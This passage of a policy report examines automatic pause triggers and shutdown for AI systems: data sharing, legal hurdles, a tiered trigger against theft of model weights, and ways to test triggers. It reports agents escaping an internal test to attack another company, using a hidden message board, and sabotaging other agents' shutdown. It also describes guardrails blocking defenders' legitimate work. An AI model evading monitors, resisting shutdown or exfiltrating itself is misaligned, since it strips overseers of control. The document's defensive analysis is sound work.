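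Cryptographic methods can add up the figures without revealing them. In a common design, three independent servers do the sum:

1. Each company splits its figure into three random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each server.
2. Each server adds the parts it has received.
3. The servers use their three sums to work out the total, or only whether the total is above a threshold.

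The table shows three companies with figures of 40, 70 and 55. All the arithmetic leaves out the thousands, so company A's parts add up to 2,040, which counts as 40.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 310 | 905 | 825 | 40 |
| Company B | 620 | 118 | 332 | 70 |
| Company C | 207 | 451 | 397 | 55 |
| Sum | 137 | 474 | 554 | 165 |

No server can work out a company's figure from the part it holds. To reveal only that the total is above a threshold of 150, the servers run a further calculation on their sums without adding them together. This takes several rounds of messages between the servers.

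The method keeps the figures secret but doesn't stop a company from entering a false number. The figures can also leak if the servers' operators combine the data they hold, or if companies work together. For example, companies A and B could vary their own entries from hour to hour and note when the answer changed, which would reveal roughly what C had entered.

| Method | Delay after a reading | Privacy cost | Trust needed |
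|---|---|---|---|
| Central feed | About a second | High, since the processor receives every holder's figures | Holders send true readings, and the processor keeps them safe |
| Local rules | Seconds after a local threshold | Low, since others learn only that a holder had an alarm | Holders run the agreed rule and do not suppress alarms |
| Cryptographic total | Seconds to minutes | Very low if the servers reveal only a yes or no | Holders enter true figures, and the servers' operators do not collude |

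These delays are rough estimates for small messages. Each method still depends on honest contributors, so an outside auditor would need to test the sensors.

### What made holders contribute elsewhere

The feed of US share prices shows that competitors can continuously send data to a central processor. In 1975 Congress told the SEC to create a national market system. Under the rules that followed, exchanges must send their quotes and trades to central processors, which publish a combined feed in well under a thousandth of a second. The exchanges share the income from selling the feed, so they have a financial reason to contribute as well as a legal duty. Quoted prices are also hardly secret, because their purpose is to attract trades.

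Centralising the data creates a single point of failure. On 22 August 2013, the central data processor for Nasdaq-listed shares failed, and trading in those shares stopped for about three hours. If missing data counted as a signal to pause, the failure of a central AI feed could likewise pause every contributor.

Companies in many industries share information about cyber threats through information sharing and analysis centres. Banks set up theirs in 1999. Members pass on signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address, so these centres resemble the system of local alarms. A bank has a reason to contribute because another member's warning may later protect it.

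The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also helps, by limiting companies' liability when they share threat information with one another or with the government. It was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep a renewal to 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version would also require the federal government to be able to share threat information in real time. In the Senate, Rand Paul had insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

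Voluntary contributions can fall sharply even with this protection. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. A major cause was the loss of one large federal contributor. An AI trigger would be unreliable if it depended on a total that could fall so much when one participant left.

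The monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty is the closest precedent for sharing between rival governments. Its more than 300 stations record ground shaking, sound waves or radioactive material and send digitally signed data to a centre in Vienna. After North Korea's test in February 2013, member states received the first automatic results in little more than an hour. The treaty has not entered into force, but countries contribute because they get everyone else's data in return, and the treaty's organisation pays for much of the network.

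Countries can still withhold data when it matters most. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian military test site, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped transmitting. Such gaps do fairly little harm to the network because stations in other countries can detect the same explosion. A chip counter at an AI company would cover only that company, so if the company stopped sharing its data, counters elsewhere could not replace it.

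None of these systems uses cryptography to compute a total from private figures. Employers in Boston have used a similar method since 2016 to calculate pay gaps without revealing any firm's wages, but only in occasional surveys. The method would need much more testing before it could safely trigger a pause.

### AI channels in late 2026

Several AI developers already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A voluntary agreement announced in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). A member might describe a new way of bypassing safeguards so that the others can prepare. Such warnings are useful, but quite different from a continuous count of agents or an alarm that software acts on. In a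 May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against confusing information sharing with incident reporting and emergency response.

Outside evaluators may soon have closer access to the data. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to embed evaluators from other organisations, and METR's six days at OpenAI showed some of what such evaluators can find. The six companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An evaluator who reads logs would be too slow to trigger a pause, and would be better used to check that a company's sensors work and that nobody has switched off its local rule.

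The US government has been building channels for incident reports since October. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked defence official Emil Michael to design the process, Hoefer reports. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that include ways to share incidents and near-misses with the agencies. Their definition of a control incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise an operator's controls (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). An agent's use of a hidden message board would probably qualify even if no outsider was harmed. National reporting standards were still in progress as of 12 November (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered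 cyberattacks*).

CISA could become the first body to receive reports from both AI developers and victims of cyber incidents. A separate rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, would require companies in 16 critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the agency, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. CISA could then match victims' reports with developers', though usually days after the event. A self-regulatory organisation might provide a faster system. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to form one (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), and it could collect alarms from competitors without passing one company's data to another.

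The EU has stronger powers to obtain information. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. These powers can help establish what happened, but document requests don't provide data in real time.

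Other governments want faster notice but do not yet have a system to receive it. Singapore asked major AI companies in October to share incident details immediately. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI agreed to alert affected organisations as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. Waiting for confidence makes sense for an email that may alarm a government, but an automatic channel would have to carry weaker evidence, labelled with its degree of uncertainty.

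The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe a bilateral communication channel but differ on whether to call the technology AI or "super intelligence". The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen a week later ended with a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

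Even with a working hotline, the US and Chinese governments would have little to share if they lacked information from their own companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that the White House accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets reporting deadlines. In China, several agencies share oversight, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot inspect a company's internal logs. The hotline could still help one government assure the other that an AI agent's attack was an accident. Both countries would need domestic systems that produce alarms before they could have an automatic trigger.

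### Legal objections and replies

Competition law is a particular problem for sharing live data. Current figures on computing use could reveal when a rival was short of capacity or about to release a model, and could help companies coordinate prices. Until 2023, US antitrust guidance written for health care, which other industries also followed, treated some data exchanges as safe. A third party had to collect the data, at least five companies had to contribute, none could supply more than a quarter of the total, and the figures had to be more than three months old, which would make them useless for a trigger.

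The best way to address the antitrust concern is to keep companies' figures from their competitors. Companies could send only alarms to an independent body, or use cryptography to combine their figures and reveal only whether the total passes a limit. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust claims. It probably covers the internet addresses used by an agent that is attacking another company, but a routine count of agents or chips is much harder to describe as threat information.

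Sharing computing data could also expose trade secrets, because a sudden rise could reveal a secret training run. Publishing only the industry total would give limited protection when a few companies account for most of it, since rivals could often guess whose run had started. Sharing only alarms would reveal less, but even those could affect share prices. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and once it is listed, news that its systems had set off an alarm could move its share price. The people receiving the alarms would need rules against trading on them.

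Privacy law restricts the contents of messages most tightly. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that store or carry the public's messages from disclosing them, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It lets companies give other customer records to private organisations more freely than to government. How far the Act applies to AI services is not fully settled, but where it does apply, a private clearing house could receive these records more easily than a government one. Most of the signals discussed here can be measured with counts alone, so companies could leave out message contents and customers' names.

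Monitoring can itself create legal risk. CNA notes that the 2015 law protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance. If the law lapsed, companies might collect less data as well as share less.

National security is a stronger objection to a central feed than to alarms. A live map of computing use would show a spy or saboteur which data centres mattered most, and some of those sites may run classified work. Local rules could operate inside a classified network, and officials could decide beforehand which alarms could leave it. Governments that do not trust each other might accept similar limits, as they do in the test-ban network, but only if each side believed the other's alarms were genuine.

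Fear of a lawsuit may matter more to a developer than a change in the law. Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, describes an effort to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI attacks overwhelm. Protecting those victims would improve the record of harm, but developers would be encouraged to share the warning signs that precede it only if they were protected too.

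## How much should a trigger stop, and how could it be tested?

A trigger should stop only as much as its evidence justifies. A doubtful signal may be good enough to slow one connection for a few minutes, but not to halt a service that millions of people use. A company can also test a trigger for a small pause fairly thoroughly before letting it act. A trigger meant for a rare catastrophe is much harder to test, since there are almost no past examples.

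### Matching the pause to the evidence

Feldgoise and colleagues note that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and they argue that different incidents need different measures. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the provider can block their network address or API access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures, and those responsible for them would have to coordinate.

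How much to pause therefore depends partly on whether the signal shows where the trouble is. A rise in total API traffic does not identify an account to stop, so it could only trigger a broad pause. If an agent opens a decoy password file, the signal identifies that agent, and the pause could be limited to it.

Feldgoise and colleagues ask where an incident comes from, who can stop it, and how anyone will verify that the intervention worked. People can look for these answers during an incident, but the designers of an automatic trigger need them beforehand. They have to name the connection, account or machine to stop, its owner, and the reading that would confirm the stop. If they can't, the signal should only alert staff.

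Gruetzemacher sorts measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility, Class 1 measures restrict data centres or networks more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. He thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2. A false trip at that level could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

He does allow circuit breakers in Class 1, such as dividing up a national network. None of the AI signals available in 2026 seems good enough to trigger one, so for now automatic pauses should stay within Class 0.

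### What a mistaken pause costs

The closest AI example is the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that users in the United Kingdom lost access without warning. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for the disruption. No estimate of customers' losses appears to be public.

Two large computer failures give a rough idea of how much disruption a broader stop might cause. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted many websites and apps.

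| Event | What stopped | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate | Hours to days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, according to the insurer Parametrix |
| Amazon, 2025 | Many services that relied on the Virginia site | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses, according to the analytics firm CyberCube |
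| Anthropic, 2026 | Two models, for all customers | 19 days for Fable 5 | No public figure |

These loss estimates cover different groups and kinds of loss, so they are not directly comparable. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. A pause planned to be short can also last much longer if systems don't restart properly.

The disruption a pause causes also depends on whether customers have an alternative. After the June order, customers could still use Anthropic's other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chizhik argues in *Frontier model offline by official order* (2026) that a customer's own system design determines whether such an order causes an outage or a smooth switch to another model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says in ITPro's *Preparing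 for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model.

A rough estimate of the cost is

(length of pause + recovery time) × loss per hour without a fallback × share of work that has none.

Suppose a pause would cost customers $10 million an hour if none of them had a fallback, but half of the work has one. A 15-minute pause would cost $1.25 million if everything restarted immediately afterward (0.25 × $10 million × 0.5). If recovery took two more hours, the total would be $11.25 million.

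A trigger that paused several providers at once would also leave many customers without a fallback. The disruption could then be greater than the total from pausing each provider at a different time, which is another reason to avoid a single trigger for the whole industry.

### People who need AI during an emergency

Security teams may need AI most when a trigger is most likely to fire. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safety guardrails on commercial models blocked some of its work, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). The company used a Chinese open model instead. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders facing such an attack need tools close to the frontier within hours or even minutes.

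Pausing OpenAI's customer services would not have stopped that attack, because the agents were running in an internal test. It would only have taken tools away from defenders. A trigger should stop the suspected activity, even when a public service is easier to switch off.

During a pause, a hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records could return to reading them in full, but its staff would work more slowly, possibly when they had more patients. Providers could exempt hospitals, emergency services and security teams from broad pauses, but would have to verify and label their accounts beforehand. A provider that cannot tell these users apart from others has to stop everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

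Exempt accounts would attract thieves, so the exemption should cover only pauses triggered by someone else's activity. If a hospital's own account were used to attack other computers, the provider should still suspend it.

Hospitals also need a way to work without AI, however good the exemptions are. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know its side effects will be manageable.

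### A three-level trigger for outgoing data

Outgoing data is the strongest of the escape signals. Suppose a developer stores a 1-terabyte model in a protected network with a 10-gigabit connection to the outside. The signal is the amount of unapproved data that has left the network in the past 30 days. Approved backups and answers to customers don't count, so catching a theft hidden in those answers would require another detector.

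| Level | Illustrative threshold | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle and alert | 5 gigabytes | Network equipment slows unapproved traffic to 100 megabits per second and alerts staff | Staff approve the transfer or block it |
| Suspend | 50 gigabytes | Equipment closes the unapproved connections and suspends the jobs using them for 30 minutes | Jobs restart without outside connections, which staff must restore |
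| Halt | 50 gigabytes, plus evidence that data is still leaving by another route | The system asks an authorised person to stop every job that can read the model's weights | Staff confirm that they have closed the route and removed the cause |

At full speed, a thief would copy 5 gigabytes in 4 seconds and reach 50 gigabytes 36 seconds later. The throttle would extend those 36 seconds to an hour. If nobody responded, the suspension would still stop the transfer after about 5 per cent of the model had left.

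Restarting the jobs without outside connections follows Gruetzemacher's suggestion that systems should return in a "safe mode" until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The restarted jobs could still attack other machines inside the network, so any job that a behavioural monitor has also flagged should stay suspended. If nobody answers the request for a full halt, the connections stay closed and the suspension continues for another 30 minutes.

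The developer can work out how much evidence each level needs by applying the break-even rule from the false-alarm calculations to the extra cost and benefit of each step. The figures below are invented and based on a complete theft causing $1 billion of harm.

| Step | Extra cost if the alarm is false | Extra harm prevented if the theft is real | Lowest probability of theft that justifies the step |
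|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | $1,000 | $500 million | 0.0002% |
| Suspend | $100,000 | $400 million | 0.025% |
| Halt | $100 million | $50 million | 67% |

The halt needs much stronger evidence because it costs more and because the smaller pauses have already prevented most of the harm. If the thief got around them, a halt might prevent $900 million of harm, and a 10 per cent probability would be enough to justify it. Evidence that the suspension has failed is therefore a good reason to consider a halt.

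### Leaving people out of the throttle and suspension

The main argument for making the throttle and suspension automatic is speed, since nobody can investigate an alert in 4 seconds. An unnecessary half-hour suspension of a few jobs also does little harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that because automated overseers can react faster than people, they may need permission to interrupt agents. They also suggest procedures for safely resuming work after an unwarranted stop.

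An automatic rule also doesn't depend on staff recognising an unfamiliar danger. OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June. The company later acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 2 September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the company plans several levels of response, up to a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

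The case against automatic stops is that a person may have information that the rule doesn't take into account. For example, a network engineer might recognise a large transfer as an urgent backup before a storm. A vandal can also learn the threshold and trip it repeatedly. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if it is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards".

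Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If it has sent a payment instruction, stopping it may not cancel the payment, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* explains. An agent stopped while moving records between databases could leave some in both and others in neither. A sudden throttle might also alert a hostile agent, which could switch to another route.

The case for an automatic pause is stronger for outgoing data, because staff can approve large transfers in advance and a suspended job can usually resume. Agents that make payments or control machinery need a different rule, such as refusing new tasks but finishing the current step unless that step is dangerous.

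A person can still decide whether to restart after an automatic stop. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has a system for long tasks in which a monitor can pause a session and the user decides whether to continue. But users may want their work finished, so the security team should decide after a suspected theft of model weights.

### Testing a trigger before it has power

There are four main ways to test a trigger before relying on it, and each answers a different question.

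| Test | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | How early the rule would have fired | Whether it would catch a different kind of incident |
| Running without effect | How often the rule trips in normal work | What would happen after a real pause |
| Injected test signals | Whether the sensors and switches respond, and how quickly | Whether a real attack would resemble the test |
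| Live drill | Whether activity stops and restarts safely | Whether the trigger would recognise an emergency |

A replay applies the rule to stored records, which should include ordinary weeks as well as incidents. OpenAI ran an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions requiring special permission, on records from the July attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

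Stored records cannot show how agents would have responded to a pause. OpenAI partly addressed this by rerunning a small set of internal environments in which its long-task model had misbehaved. IT Brief UK reports that the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions. In a rerun, the model can try another route, but it may also behave differently for unrelated reasons.

Running a trigger without effect means recording each time it would have started a pause but letting work continue. Staff then investigate each case. For the data trigger, the trial should include at least one model release, because approved and unapproved transfers may both increase then.

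A 90-day trial gives only a rough estimate of how often a trigger will trip. If the trigger never fired during the trial, its true rate could still be as high as 12 trips a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Four false trips would suggest about 16 a year, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 42.

The closest AI example is OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents, which reviewed tens of millions of task records over about five months. AI News reports that it rated each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and alerted people to possible problems. Blocking actions before they happened was a goal for later. To test a pause trigger this way, OpenAI would also need to record what each alert would have stopped and whether stopping it would have been right.

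A developer can check the whole route from sensor to switch by injecting test signals. For example, it could send 6 gigabytes of random data out of the protected network without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long the throttle took to start. If 29 such tests all succeeded, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the trigger catches at least 90 per cent of transfers like these. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent would take 299 tests, all successful.

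Those percentages apply only to attacks that resemble those tested. A harder test would have attacking agents try to get a file of dummy weights out unnoticed. OpenAI says it is adding decoys and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

In a live drill, the operator actually stops something. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" in which an organisation tells agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach its systems. It also recommends testing agents while they are working as a team.

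Shutdown drills with teams of agents matter because one agent may interfere with another's shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested 17 models and found such interference in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. These were controlled experiments, so the percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, but they suggest that switching off one agent at a time is too easy a test.

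Drills appear to be rare. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. A company could first test a pause on one group of machines when demand is low, then repeat the drill when demand is higher. US stock exchanges run industry-wide tests of the market halt, and since 2022 their rules have required certain trading firms to take part in at least one a year.

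As of early December 2026, no AI company or government appears to have published a full trial of an automatic pause trigger. OpenAI has carried out parts of one, but it reported the results itself. Newsom's September order called for ongoing independent checks that emergency shutdown mechanisms work, according to Financial Express. Those checks should also cover the triggers, because a working shutdown mechanism is little use if its trigger never fires.

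### The shortage of past emergencies

More testing can reduce uncertainty about false trips, but the rate of missed emergencies is harder to estimate. If a rule caught all five known incidents in a replay, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that it catches more than about 55 per cent of similar ones. This holds only if the developer did not use the same five incidents to choose the rule. Keeping some incidents aside for the final test is better, but with so few available, it leaves fewer for choosing the threshold.

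Smaller incidents can provide more examples. OpenAI built tests from failures of its long-task model and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. But the failures people notice may not be the most harmful, and a much more capable system might avoid the mistakes that exposed earlier models.

The throttle and suspension will produce evidence if they trip a few times a year and staff record the cause each time. A real emergency may never test the full halt, so its threshold will remain largely a matter of judgement.
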